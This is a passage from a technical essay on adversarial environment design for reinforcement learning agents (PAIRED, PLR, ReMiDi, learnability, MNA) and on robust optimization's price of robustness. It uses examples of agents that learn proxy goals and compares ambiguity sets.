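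The cheese mazes meet these conditions, since successes earn between 0.88 and 1 and failures earn 0. The A and B example doesn't meet them, because no policy succeeds in both environments.

### A second agent to measure regret

PAIRED, Dennis and colleagues' method, estimates regret with a second agent called the antagonist. Both agents play each new environment several times, and the estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the main agent's average return. PAIRED rewards the antagonist and the environment-building adversary for making this difference large.

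A sealed maze earns the adversary nothing, because both agents score zero there. The adversary has to build mazes that the antagonist can solve and the main agent can't.

PAIRED's regret estimate can miss skills that neither agent has learned, because both agents learn from the same mazes. Mead and colleagues tested PAIRED in mazes where the agent sometimes had to fetch a key to open a locked door before reaching the goal. If neither agent has learned to use a key, both fail and the estimated regret is zero, so the adversary has little incentive to build mazes that need one. The main agent did extremely poorly on test mazes that required the key. In mazes without keys, PAIRED did about as well as domain randomization.

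The same weakness could hide a proxy goal. If both mice learned to run to the corner, neither would reach cheese placed elsewhere, so the estimated regret would be close to zero in the mazes where training could correct them.

PAIRED is also slow to train. In the key mazes, a run took about 24 hours, compared with 12 for domain randomization and 7 for a version of PLR. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead found PLR slower than domain randomization, which suggests that such comparisons depend a good deal on the implementation.

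### How much irreducible regret can cost

Even an adversary with perfect estimates can reduce the agent's capability when the agent can't see everything. Abdel Sadek and colleagues bound this loss in their Theorem 3. Let M be the lowest achievable maximum regret, and let R(P) be the irreducible regret under the nominal distribution P, meaning the lowest average regret any available policy can achieve there. As before, π₀ is the policy with the highest average return under P.

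1. Average regret under P is, as shown earlier, a fixed term minus V(π, P), so π₀ has the lowest average regret, R(P).
2. Subtracting one policy's average regret from the other's cancels that term and leaves V(π₀, P) − V(π, P) = G(π, P) − R(P).
3. If π is within ε of the lowest achievable maximum regret, its regret is at most M + ε in every environment, and therefore also on average.

Putting these together gives:

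V(π₀, P) − V(π, P) ≤ M − R(P) + ε

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call M − R(P) the irreducible regret gap. It is large when the agent can do little to reduce its regret in the worst environments but could do well in ordinary ones. When the agent sees everything and can learn the best response to each environment, M and R(P) are both zero and the limit is ε. The proof works for any restricted set of policies, so it also covers a network too small to learn every response.

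In the A and B example, M is 0.091. R(P) is 0.01, because always playing a loses 0.1 in a tenth of environments. The gap is 0.081, exactly the price of robustness in the table, so the limit can't be tightened in general.

The T-junctions described earlier, where the agent has to guess which way to turn, are much worse. M is 1 there, and if the nominal distribution contains only ordinary solvable mazes, R(P) is zero, so the gap is 1. The reward in those mazes is at most 0.9, so the theorem doesn't rule out an agent that fails all of them.

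### Why learning stalls

Theorem 3 shows only that such an agent can exist, but the stalled learning that Beukman and colleagues describe can produce one. Once the agent guesses at the T-junctions, it can't reduce its regret there and the adversary can't find other environments with higher regret, so the mix of training environments stops changing.

In one of several tasks built to test this, the agent chooses among 64 levers, with a reward of 1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other. The adversary decides whether the agent can see the answer, and hiding it multiplies the reward by 10. Guessing when the answer is hidden gives a regret of about 19.7, while always pulling the wrong lever when the answer is visible gives a regret of only 2. The adversary therefore almost always hid the answer. PLR⊥ agents learned to guess, the best they could do in those levels, but failed to pull the correct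 lever when they could see it.

In another task, simulated robots with four kinds of body had to walk while the adversary disturbed their movements. The adversary could also set a different challenge, in which the robot had to perform one particular action without being told which, for a large reward or penalty. It mostly chose the guessing challenge. Beukman and colleagues then tested the robots on walking without any disturbance, which comes close to measuring ordinary capability. This table shows their average returns, along with those of ReMiDi, a method designed to prevent the problem:

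| Body | Adversary seeking low return | Adversary seeking regret (PLR⊥) | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −49 | −50 | 257 |
| Half-Cheetah | −16 | −19 | 321 |
| Hopper | 86 | 67 | 193 |
| Walker | 148 | 126 | 344 |

In the ReMiDi robot experiments, a much better walking policy was available, so training against the regret-seeking adversary reduced return by at least 126 points for every robot body. It did no better than training against the adversary that seeks low return. Replacing maximin with minimax regret solves the problem of unsolvable mazes, but it doesn't help with environments where success depends on luck.

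Beukman and colleagues deliberately filled these tasks with irreducible regret, and they note that stalled learning has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can often do well on every level. Another is that the regret estimates in use are too inaccurate to keep selecting environments where regret can't be reduced. In Keys and Chests, calculating the best returns exactly let ACCEL prevent goal misgeneralization, but in a task with hidden information, the same accuracy could keep the agent training on those environments and stop it from learning anything else.

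### Moving on from environments the agent cannot improve

ReMiDi, which Beukman and colleagues introduced as a proof of concept, keeps the protection of minimax regret and then improves the agent elsewhere. In its ideal form, it works as follows:

1. The agent and a regret-seeking adversary train until neither can do better.
2. The program fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that could arise in the environments this adversary chose.
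3. A new adversary chooses among the remaining environments, and the agent learns how to act in situations that it has not met before.
4. The program repeats the last two steps until the adversaries have covered every environment.

The resulting policy satisfies what Beukman and colleagues call Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret. They prove that each round leaves regret unchanged in the environments already covered and never raises the highest regret in the rest. In the T-junction example, the agent first learns to guess at the junctions, then trains on ordinary mazes. In their experiments, ReMiDi agents solved more unfamiliar mazes than PLR⊥ agents, and always found the correct lever when they could see the answer.

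The method is harder to apply in practice than in theory. The experiments used a fixed amount of training per round because it is hard to tell when training has reached an equilibrium. They also used a single network, so learning in later rounds could disturb behaviour learned earlier. The method also requires checking whether a given sequence of observations and actions could have come from an environment it has already covered. Beukman and colleagues could calculate this exactly in their tasks, but expect it to be impractical in many others.

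ReMiDi would not help in the A and B example. The two environments look identical, so the first round fixes the agent's behaviour in both, and the average return stays at 0.82. ReMiDi recovers capability lost because training stalled, but the loss here occurs because the agent has to take the same action in both environments.

### Selecting environments by learnability

Regret-seeking methods usually rely on estimates of regret, and these can be poor enough to waste training even when nothing is hidden. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested two common estimates on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. MaxMC compares the best return so far with the return the agent predicts. Positive value loss, or PVL, measures how often and by how much the agent does better than it predicted. On 2,500 levels spread evenly from never solved to always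 solved, neither estimate reliably identified the levels the agent solved only sometimes. Adversaries using them spent much of the agent's training on levels it had already mastered. Regret itself worked well in settings simple enough for it to be calculated.

Rutherford and colleagues replaced regret with learnability. If the agent solves a level with probability p, its learnability is:

p(1 − p)

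Learnability is zero for levels that the agent always or never solves, and highest, at 0.25, for those it solves half the time. By default, their program tests the agent on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. For the next 50 training updates, half of each batch comes from these levels and half is random.

This method outperformed domain randomization, PLR and ACCEL in four tasks. Rutherford and colleagues measured each agent's success on the levels where it did worst, out of 10,000 random solvable levels. This tests robustness more directly than a handful of hand-designed mazes does. Estimating p requires extra play, but on fast simulators this took much less time than the training updates.

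However, learnability can also favor mazes where the agent can't improve. An agent that guesses at a T-junction succeeds half the time, which gives the T-junction the highest possible score. The random half of each batch would keep ordinary mazes in training, but the selected half could still be wasted on T-junctions. Mazes with hidden levers are less of a problem, because their learnability is only about 0.015 when the agent guesses correctly once in 64 tries.

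Proxy goals are a more serious problem. A mouse that seeks the corner and never reaches the cheese has a success rate of p = 0, so learnability gives its maze the same score as a sealed one. Exact regret would give the first maze a score of about 1 and the sealed maze 0. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralization.

Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) ran into a similar difficulty in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*. They used a language model to write new training levels for Craftax, a complex survival game, and selected levels by learnability. Without a large bonus for completing a level's stated goal, agents ignored the goal and collected the game's easier rewards. Their low success rate then made the level look too hard, although they had not been trying to complete it. With the bonus, the method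 achieved a 17% higher average return than the strongest alternative. But the bonus works only because the designers can specify the intended goal in each level.

### A better estimate of regret

Mead and colleagues kept regret as the target and tried to estimate it better. Their estimate, maximised negative advantage (MNA), is based on moments when the agent did worse than its own predictions suggested it could.

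Suppose an agent picks up a key and predicts a return of 0.8, then wanders away from the door until its prediction drops to 0.1. If the first prediction was accurate and the environment is deterministic, some policy could have earned 0.8 from that point, by reaching the same position and then acting as the agent normally does. The highest such value along the agent's path is therefore a lower limit on the best achievable return. Subtracting the agent's expected return at the start gives a lower limit on regret:

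regret ≥ max over t of [ rewards before step t + predicted return from step t ] − predicted return at the start

The full estimate averages this comparison over many stretches of an episode, with later rewards discounted as usual. MNA also scores any level the agent has never solved as zero, because the agent's predictions can be too optimistic.

Mead and colleagues compared the estimates in ordinary mazes, key mazes and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. DEGen, their own level generator, builds each level as the agent explores it. The table gives average success rates on hand-designed test levels:

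| Method | Ordinary mazes | Key mazes | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| Learnability | 88% | 68% | 2% |
| PLR with PVL | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| PLR with MaxMC | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| PLR with MNA | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL with PVL | 87% | 45% | 16% |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL with MNA | 91% | 90% | 21% |
| DEGen with MNA | 96% | 93% | 49% |

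In the key mazes, changing only the regret estimate moved PLR from far below domain randomization to far above it. Training with a poor regret estimate can therefore leave an agent nearly unable to do a task that ordinary training partly teaches. However, these results do not measure how much capability an agent loses in exchange for robustness. Every test maze in that column required the key, but very few randomly generated mazes do, so an agent could fail the test and still do well under the nominal distribution.

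ACCEL did much worse with MNA than with MaxMC in Sokoban, where most random puzzles are impossible and many of the rest are hard. Mead and colleagues suggest that MaxMC may work better when many of the solvable levels are difficult. DEGen with MNA did well in all three tasks, but training took about four times as long as with PLR or ACCEL.

MNA scores unsolved levels as zero, which keeps the agent away from impossible mazes but would also remove any maze that a corner-seeking mouse had never solved. An estimate that improves general ability may therefore do little against a proxy goal that the agent always pursues.

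### When training changes what the agent believes

An agent that can't observe some fact has to act on how likely it is, and it learns that likelihood from its training environments. If an adversary makes a rare case common in training, the agent learns to expect that case.

In the A and B example, both kinds of adversary settle on the same mix at equilibrium, with B in about 91% of environments. At that mix, actions a and b earn the same on average. If the adversary makes B even slightly more common, an agent that maximizes its training return will always play b. It would then earn an average of 0.01 under the nominal distribution, compared with 0.82 for the ideal minimax-regret policy. Training has to settle close to the right balance between the two actions, but at the equilibrium mix the agent earns the same average return whatever the balance.

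*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and others, 2022) drew attention to this kind of shift and proposed a remedy, SAMPLR. As Beukman and colleagues describe it, SAMPLR trains the agent on imagined outcomes in which the hidden facts occur at their true rates. The adversary can still choose unusual environments, but the agent no longer learns false odds. SAMPLR assumes that the adversary's choices cover everything in the true distribution, and Beukman and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when the adversary picks only hopeless environments.

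Applied to A and B, the correction would restore the 90% share of A. The agent would always play a and average 0.90, so it would lose no average return by being trained against the adversary. But its return in B would go back to zero. This is sensible if the designer knows how often the hidden fact occurs, as with a fair die. If B may be much more common than the designer thinks, the correction removes the protection that the adversary was meant to provide.

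Mixing in ordinary training is a cruder way to limit the shift. Mitsides and colleagues did this by reserving 20% of each training update for the unmodified game. In the A and B example, a 20% share of nominal training would keep A in at least 18% of environments whatever the adversary did. Action b is the better choice only when A falls below about 9%, so the agent would always play a. It would again lose nothing on average and gain no protection in B.

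## What price does robust optimization theory predict?

Reserving part of training for ordinary environments is one way to limit an adversary. Researchers in robust optimization, the branch of operations research that plans for uncertain inputs, have studied such limits for decades. Their theory predicts that the performance lost to robustness starts small and grows at an increasing rate as the adversary gains freedom. This prediction requires the problem to be smooth, and many AI training problems are not.

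### A budget for errors

The term "price of robustness" comes from a 2004 paper of that name by Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim. *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025) credits them with the concept.

Early robust methods protected against every uncertain input taking its worst value at once. Bertsimas and Sim instead gave the adversary a budget, Γ, the number of inputs that can take their worst values at the same time. Setting Γ to zero gives the ordinary problem, and setting it to the number of uncertain inputs gives the original worst case.

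"The Price of Robustness" gives an example in which a planner chooses among 200 items to pack as much value as possible under a weight limit, but each item's weight may be off by up to 10%. A planner who ignores the errors packs a value of 5,592, with a roughly even chance of exceeding the limit. Protecting against errors in all 200 weights lowers the value by 5.5%. Protecting against errors in any 37 or so of the weights lowers it by only 1.54%, and the chance of exceeding the limit is at most about 0.57%.

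The smaller budget works so well because independent errors partly cancel out. Bertsimas and Sim's approximate limit on the chance of failure, for n uncertain inputs, is:

1 − Φ((Γ − 1) / √n)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The budget needed for a given level of safety therefore grows with the square root of n. The budget is about 18% of the inputs when there are 200, and would be about 2.5% when there are 10,000.

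This saving depends on the errors being independent, and failures caused by a proxy goal are not. A corner-seeking mouse fails for the same reason in nearly every maze where the cheese is away from the corner. A budget chosen on the assumption that failures cancel out would give little protection against these failures.

### Worst-case cost as ordinary cost plus fragility

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) lets the adversary change the whole mix of environments, which is closer to AI training. Gotoh and colleagues show that for small ambiguity sets, the DRO objective splits into two parts.

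Let x be a decision, such as the choice of a policy, and let c(x) be its average cost under the nominal distribution. W(x, ε) is the highest average cost the adversary can cause with an ambiguity set of size ε. Worst-case sensitivity, S(x), is then:

S(x) = limit, as ε shrinks to zero, of [ W(x, ε) − c(x) ] / g(ε)

The function g(ε) puts the size of the set on a scale where this limit makes sense. It equals ε for some kinds of set and √ε for others. Rearranging the definition gives:

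W(x, ε) = c(x) + g(ε) S(x) + a remainder that shrinks faster than g(ε)

If the set is small enough that the remainder can be ignored, DRO minimizes c(x) + g(ε) S(x), which is the ordinary cost plus a penalty for fragility. The size of the set determines the weight of the penalty. No other decision can have both lower cost and lower fragility, because its total would then be lower.

In the mazes, a perfect cheese-seeking mouse has both a lower ordinary cost and a lower sensitivity than the corner-seeking one, so choosing it requires no trade-off. Robustness has a price only when the decision with the lowest ordinary cost is more sensitive than some alternative.

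Gotoh and colleagues analyze only problems where someone makes a single decision before the uncertainty is resolved. Training a policy for an agent that takes many steps can still fit this description if the whole policy counts as the decision and the adversary picks the environment before the agent starts.

### Why the first units of robustness are cheap

Suppose the decision x is a number that can move in either direction from x₀, the value with the lowest ordinary cost. If the cost curve is smooth, it is flat at x₀, so a small step away barely raises the cost. Sensitivity usually isn't flat there, so the same step can reduce it immediately.

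The size of each effect follows from a short calculation, in which a prime marks a slope and a double prime marks curvature:

1. The robust decision minimizes c(x) + g S(x), so c′(x) + g S′(x) = 0.
2. Near x₀, c′(x) is about c″(x₀) times the step x − x₀. The step is therefore about −g S′(x₀) / c″(x₀).
3. Ordinary cost rises by about half the curvature times the step squared, which is g² S′(x₀)² / 2c″(x₀).
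4. Sensitivity falls by about g S′(x₀)² / c″(x₀).

The fall in sensitivity is proportional to g, while the nominal loss grows with g squared, so when g is small enough, the loss is much smaller than the fall in sensitivity.

Suppose a decision x has nominal loss x²/2 and sensitivity 1 − x. Without an adversary, the best choice is x = 0. An adversary of strength g adds g(1 − x) to the loss, which moves the best choice to x = g.

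| g | Nominal loss | Sensitivity | Worst-case cost if x stays at 0 | Worst-case cost of the robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

At g = 0.2, the robust choice lowers ordinary performance by 0.02 and reduces sensitivity from 1 to 0.8 and worst-case loss from 0.20 to 0.18. Doubling g to 0.4 doubles the fall in sensitivity but quadruples the drop in ordinary performance to 0.08.

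"Cheap" here means that the nominal cost rises little for each unit of sensitivity removed. The worst-case cost falls by exactly as much as the nominal cost rises, by 0.02 at g = 0.2 and by 0.08 at g = 0.4. The calculation above implies that the two changes are also equal in any smooth problem when the uncertainty set is small.

Lower sensitivity helps more than this if the real shift is larger than the designer planned for. The choice made for g = 0.2 gives up 0.02 and avoids a loss of 0.2 for each unit of harmful shift. It breaks even at a shift of 0.1, half the planned size, and at a shift of 0.4 the net gain is 0.06.

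The price of robustness is also easy to confuse with the fall in the worst-case value. *Is Noisy Data a Blessing in Disguise?* (2025) defines a "price of ambiguity" as the relative reduction in the best achievable worst-case value when the ambiguity set grows from zero. In the quadratic example, the lowest achievable worst-case loss rises from 0 to 0.18 when g rises to 0.2, but only 0.02 of that is ordinary performance given up, and the other 0.16 is harm the adversary could still do.

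### How to read a frontier

A performance–robustness frontier shows the ordinary performance and the sensitivity of the best decision for each size of ambiguity set. Its slope is the amount of ordinary performance lost per unit of sensitivity removed. For small sets, the slope at any point is about g, so at g = 0.2, removing a little more sensitivity lowers ordinary performance by about 0.2 units per unit removed.

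Gotoh and colleagues traced such a frontier for a retailer who orders stock before knowing the demand. Each item costs 2 and sells for 10, and each unit of unmet demand costs a further 4. They simulated 100 levels of demand from a mixture in which demand averages 10 nine times out of ten and 100 otherwise. Three points on the frontier were:

| Size of ambiguity set, ε | Expected profit | Sensitivity |
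|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 211 |
| 0.114 | 10.3 | 190 |
| 1.7 | 3.3 | 186 |

Between the first two points, the retailer gives up 2.9 in profit to reduce sensitivity by 21. For this kind of set, g is the square root of ε, or about 0.34. The small-set formulas predict a loss of g/2 times the fall in sensitivity, or about 3.5, which is reasonably close to the actual loss. Between the second and third points, the retailer gives up another 7.0 in profit to reduce sensitivity by only 4, so each unit of reduction costs about twelve times as much as before.

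The first stretch is only relatively cheap. It costs 22% of the expected profit and lowers sensitivity by 10% (the paper gives 7.7%, which doesn't match its own figures). Under the formulas, the nominal loss is small compared with the reduction in fragility. But when a decision earns little and is very fragile, even a small reduction in fragility can take much of its profit.

Gotoh and colleagues call this a high price of robustness and suggest changing the problem. They let the retailer pay a fair upfront fee for the option to return unsold stock. With the same order of 44 items as at ε = 1.7, expected profit stayed at 3.3 and sensitivity fell from 186 to 178. In the maze examples, letting the mouse see the cheese has a similar but much stronger effect, because it removes the conflict between ordinary and worst-case performance.

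*Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2017), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reports a much smaller loss of performance in exchange for robustness. They chose investments among ten industry portfolios using only 50 months of returns, and measured fragility by the variance of the outcome. To estimate performance on new data, they repeatedly resampled the 50 months. When the amount of robustness, δ, was set to 3, variance fell by 42% and expected utility by only 0.07%. Utility here is a curved function of the investor's return, so a 0.07% drop in utility does not mean a 0.07% drop in profit.

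A second test used logistic regression, a simple classifier, trained on 569 breast cancer records. A small amount of robustness, δ = 0.2, reduced variance by about 33% and improved the average score on resampled data by 1.1%. According to the paper's theory, the average can improve because a decision fitted to limited data varies with which data happen to be sampled, and a little robustness may reduce the harm from that variation. The possible gain is proportional to δ divided by the number of data points, so it shrinks toward zero as data accumulate. The portfolio test showed no such gain at any δ, even though it had much less data.

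### Choosing the size of the set

A designer can't draw the true frontier without knowing the true distribution. In the 2017 paper, Gotoh and colleagues estimate it by resampling:

1. Draw a new data set of the same size from the original data, with repeats allowed.
2. Find the robust decision for each of several values of δ.
3. Calculate the mean and variance of each decision's reward on the original data.
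4. Repeat this many times and combine the results into one frontier.

The designer then looks for the region where further protection starts to sacrifice a lot of performance. In the portfolio problem, the paper judges values of δ between 2 and 5 reasonable. Beyond about 10, it judges that the lost performance clearly outweighs the added protection, though it accepts that some investors might still want that protection.

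Developers often choose other training settings by which value gives the best average, but choosing δ that way would defeat its purpose. It selects δ = 0 for the portfolio, which gives no protection. For the classifier it selects δ = 0.2, although δ = 0.4 gives about the same average score as ordinary training and almost 40% less variance.

Another common rule is to make the ambiguity set large enough to contain the true distribution with 95% confidence. But the confidence level does not depend on how much protection would reduce performance. Two companies with the same data would use the same set, even if protection would take almost none of one company's profit and most of the other's. In the portfolio problem, the usual levels of 90%, 95% and 99% all gave solutions at the conservative end of the frontier.

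A designer also doesn't usually need the set to contain the true distribution, because the set can miss it in ways that don't affect how well the decision performs. Sutter, Van Parys and Kuhn (2021) note in *A General Framework for Optimal Data-Driven Optimization* that dropping this requirement has given significantly tighter guarantees on performance with new data.

With 50 resamples and ten values of δ, the resampling method requires solving the problem 500 times, which is easy for a portfolio of ten assets but would take a great deal of computation for a large neural network. AI developers could more realistically train a few models against adversaries with different amounts of freedom, then test each model on ordinary environments and on deliberately shifted ones. With so few models, they could easily miss the point where the loss in ordinary performance starts to grow.

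### Is worst-case optimization inherently too conservative?

Gotoh and colleagues present DRO as a way to trace the whole frontier between average performance and robustness, including solutions very close to those of ordinary optimization. They therefore reject the criticism that DRO is inherently too conservative, and attribute very conservative results to choosing too large an uncertainty set or to problems in which robustness requires a large loss of average performance.

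Sutter and colleagues defend DRO on different grounds. They compare all methods that use data to choose a decision and predict its loss. They require the probability that the true loss exceeds the prediction to shrink at a chosen exponential rate as data accumulate. They prove that, under certain statistical conditions, the method with the lowest predicted loss in the long run must solve a DRO problem, with the chosen rate as the size of the ambiguity set.

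So DRO need not be more cautious than the guarantee requires. But a critic could accept the proof and still say that the guarantee isn't worth the performance it gives up. Someone who cares only about average performance, and doesn't mind predictions that are sometimes too optimistic, has no reason to ask for the guarantee.

The reply by Gotoh and colleagues is persuasive as long as the designer can adjust the size of the ambiguity set. The maze experiments had no such adjustment. Their regret-seeking adversaries could choose any maze the generator or editing process produced, with no explicit limit on how far the training mix moved from the nominal one. When this training reduced ordinary performance only slightly, the reason was that one policy could do well in every maze, which has little to do with the theory of small ambiguity sets. In a task where ordinary and worst-case performance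 conflict, an unrestricted adversary would push the system to the end of the frontier where it gives up the most ordinary performance, and the charge of conservatism would be fair.

### Where the prediction fails

The approximation requires a small remainder, so it becomes less reliable as the set grows. In 2017, Gotoh and colleagues stated that their results do not cover large values of δ. In their experiments, average performance fell faster at high δ while the reduction in variance shrank, much as happened with the retailer.

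Small sets can also break the pattern if the best decision isn't in the smooth interior of the range. For the mouse that can't see the cheese, average return is linear in the probability of going top-left, so the best ordinary policy is at the edge of the range, where the mouse always goes top-left. The loss in average return therefore stayed at zero until the adversary's limit passed one half, then jumped. A designer who tested only modest limits would have no warning of the jump.

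A similar pattern appears in choices among a few fixed options. In *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty*, Norris, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulated placing 20 military assets among eight bases. They made the planning scenarios gradually more hostile and tested the resulting placements against 50 very hostile scenarios, averaging over five runs. Changes of up to 0.2 on their hostility scale made almost no difference because they rarely changed the ranking of the bases. At 0.4, the placements lost 2.1% of their ordinary value. At 0.8, they lost 10.7%, while worst-case readiness improved by 18%.

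In Norris and colleagues' own figures, placements that gave up 2.1% of ordinary value had achieved only about a fifth of the total improvement in readiness. This doesn't support their conclusion that most of the protection comes from giving up under 3%. The loss per unit of readiness gained then stayed roughly constant, and the first units did not have the especially small losses that the smooth theory predicts.

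Part of the theory still holds for neural networks. If the network is fixed and the set is small, its worst-case loss is still its ordinary loss plus g times its sensitivity, by the definition of sensitivity. But the performance given up for robustness may not grow with g squared. The 2017 theorem behind that claim assumes that the reward is strictly concave, which rules out several separate peaks, and that the optimizer finds the best robust decision. Neural network training doesn't meet the first condition and can't guarantee the second.

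The resulting error can go in either direction. Two networks may have almost the same ordinary performance but very different sensitivity, as the corner-seeking and cheese-seeking mice do. A developer could then gain a great deal of robustness with almost no loss of ordinary performance. But moving from one network to the other means learning a different strategy, which is not a small step from x₀. A weak adversary might leave the corner rule in place, and a strong one might stall training before the mouse learns anything better. The formulas cannot predict which will happen, because they compare finished solutions and leave out how training reaches them.

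## How does the choice of ambiguity set change the price?

Two ambiguity sets can protect equally well against a proxy goal but reduce ordinary performance by very different amounts, because they differ in what else they allow the adversary to do. A set large enough to make a rare kind of maze common may also let the adversary exaggerate difficulties unrelated to the proxy goal, and the system then loses performance by guarding against those too.

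### Six families of sets

In the table below, P is the nominal distribution and Q is an alternative the adversary may choose. Cost is anything the designer wants to keep low, such as regret. The last column gives the worst-case sensitivity, the kind of fragility that a small ambiguity set penalizes. Gotoh and colleagues derive it for the first five families. The entry for groups follows from the same calculation if the adversary can move a share ε of the total weight to any group.

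| Family | Which Q the set contains | What the adversary can do | Fragility it penalizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth divergences (KL, chi-squared) | Those whose divergence from P is at most ε | Raise each environment's weight according to how far its cost exceeds the average | Standard deviation of cost |
| Total variation | Those where the absolute changes in probability add up to at most ε | Move ε/2 of the probability from the cheapest environment to the costliest | Half the gap between highest and lowest cost |
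| Ratio cap (CVaR) | Those that multiply no probability by more than 1 + ε | Scale up the costliest environments and drop the cheapest | Average cost minus lowest cost |
| Mixture | (1 − ε) of P plus ε of any distribution on P's environments | Put a share ε on the costliest environment | Highest cost minus average cost |
| Wasserstein ball | Those reachable by moving probability an average distance of at most ε | Replace environments with nearby ones, including new ones | Steepest rise in cost per unit of distance |
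| Predefined groups | Those that reweight groups but keep the mix inside each group | Raise the weight of the worst group | Worst group's average cost minus overall average |

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the sum of q ln(q/p) over all environments, where p and q are an environment's probabilities under P and Q. Chi-squared distance is the sum of (q − p)²/p. A cap on the ratio q/p corresponds to conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. With a cap of 1 + ε, the worst-case loss is the average loss over the worst 1/(1 + ε) fraction of the nominal distribution.

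The choice of ambiguity set can reverse which of two policies counts as more fragile. Suppose training a mouse to find cheese in mazes can produce only two policies. The first seeks the corner and loses the full reward of 1 in the 0.1% of mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. The second seeks the cheese but takes detours, and so loses 0.05 in half of all mazes. On average, the first policy loses 0.001 and the second loses 0.025.

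| Fragility measure | Corner-seeking mouse | Slow cheese-seeking mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| Half the gap between highest and lowest | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Average minus lowest | 0.001 | 0.025 |
| Highest minus average | 0.999 | 0.025 |

By the robustness measure that applies to small ratio caps, the corner-seeking mouse is 25 times as robust as the other mouse. A small cap can raise the probability of rare failures only slightly, so they stay rare. The corner-seeking mouse has the higher worst-case loss only when the cap exceeds 50, so a designer who chose a cap of 10, thinking it generous, would select this mouse even though it has the wrong goal.

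Gotoh and colleagues found a similar reversal with the retailer described earlier, who orders stock before knowing the demand. The order with the highest expected profit is 24 items. A chi-squared set raises the order to 44, while a ratio cap of 1.45 lowers it to 18. Ordering less cuts off the highest profits, and a small ratio cap penalizes only that side of the distribution. But ordering less also leaves more demand unmet when demand is high, which causes the largest losses. The retailer with the ratio cap therefore has a lower expected profit and more exposure to large losses than one who ignores robustness.

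In the same problem, a Wasserstein ball leaves the ordinary decision optimal over a wide range of set sizes, so robustness has no price and no benefit there. This is because the steepest rise in cost is 10 per unit of demand for any order between the lowest and highest simulated demand, and changing the order within that range doesn't reduce it.

Gotoh and colleagues recommend first looking at how costs are distributed under the ordinary decision, then choosing a set that penalizes the part that looks dangerous. They tested this on a portfolio of 30 industry indices, chosen to reduce the average loss in the worst 10% of months. Each set reduced its own kind of fragility with the least loss of performance. The chi-squared set came between total variation and the ratio cap on both of their measures, which may make it a reasonable compromise for a designer who doesn't know which kind of fragility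 matters. But the family does not always matter. In the retailer's problem, KL, total variation and one kind of mixture all produced the same range of orders, because the retailer's only choice was how much to order.

### Making a rare maze a hundred times more common

Suppose proxy-distinguishing mazes have a nominal probability of 0.001, and the designer wants the adversary to be able to raise it to 0.10. For KL divergence, the set needs a radius of:

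0.10 × ln(0.10/0.001) + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.999) ≈ 0.37 nats

(A nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural.) For chi-squared distance it is:

0.099²/0.001 + 0.099²/0.999 ≈ 9.8

Raising an event's probability from 0.1% to 10% requires a chi-squared radius of about 9.8, or 4.9 in papers that put a factor of ½ in front of the formula, including the one by Gotoh and colleagues. The same change requires a total variation radius of 0.099 + 0.099 = 0.198, or a cap of 100 on the probability ratio. A mixture that gives the adversary 10% of the weight raises the probability slightly further, to 10.09%.

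All five sets now allow the same increase in the rare mazes. A second difficulty, unrelated to where the cheese is, shows what else they allow. Before reaching the cheese, the mouse must go through one of two doors. One is locked, but the mouse can't see which, and choosing the locked door ends the episode with no reward. The left door is open in 90% of mazes and the right door in the other 10%. A cheese-seeking mouse gets the highest average return, about 0.90, by always going left. If the adversary can make the right door the open one in more than half of mazes, the best worst-case policy is to toss a coin, for a return of 0.50.

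| Set | Size needed | Right-door mazes can rise from 10% to | Price in this task | Upper limit on the price in any task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.37 nats | 43% | 0 | 0.42 |
| Chi-squared distance | 9.8 | 100% | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| Total variation | 0.198 | 20% | 0 | 0.10 |
| Ratio cap | 100 | 100% | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Mixture | 10% | 19% | 0 | 0.10 |

A ratio cap of 100 allows one rare kind of maze to become a hundred times more common, as the designer wanted. But it also lets the adversary build its whole distribution from the 1% of the nominal mix where the mouse does worst and drop the other 99%, which is nearly everything the mouse will ordinarily meet. The chi-squared set has almost the same problem, because its radius has to be very large before a probability of 0.001 can grow a hundredfold. Under the 10% mixture, every maze keeps at least 90% of its nominal probability.

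The last column comes from a short argument. Let π₀ be the best ordinary policy, π₁ the robust policy, and W(π) the lowest average return the adversary can force on π.

1. The set contains the nominal distribution, so V(π₁, P) is at least W(π₁).
2. The robust policy has the best worst case, so W(π₁) is at least W(π₀).
3. The price, V(π₀, P) − V(π₁, P), is therefore at most V(π₀, P) − W(π₀).

So the price can't exceed the harm the adversary could do to the ordinary policy. With returns between 0 and 1, moving 9.9% of the probability can lower an average by at most 0.099, whatever the task. This makes total variation and mixtures attractive when a designer knows little about the task. A mixture is also simple to apply in training, since the designer can give the adversary a tenth of each batch and draw the rest from the nominal distribution. The limit assumes a well-trained policy, so it doesn't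 cover the losses from stalled learning described earlier.

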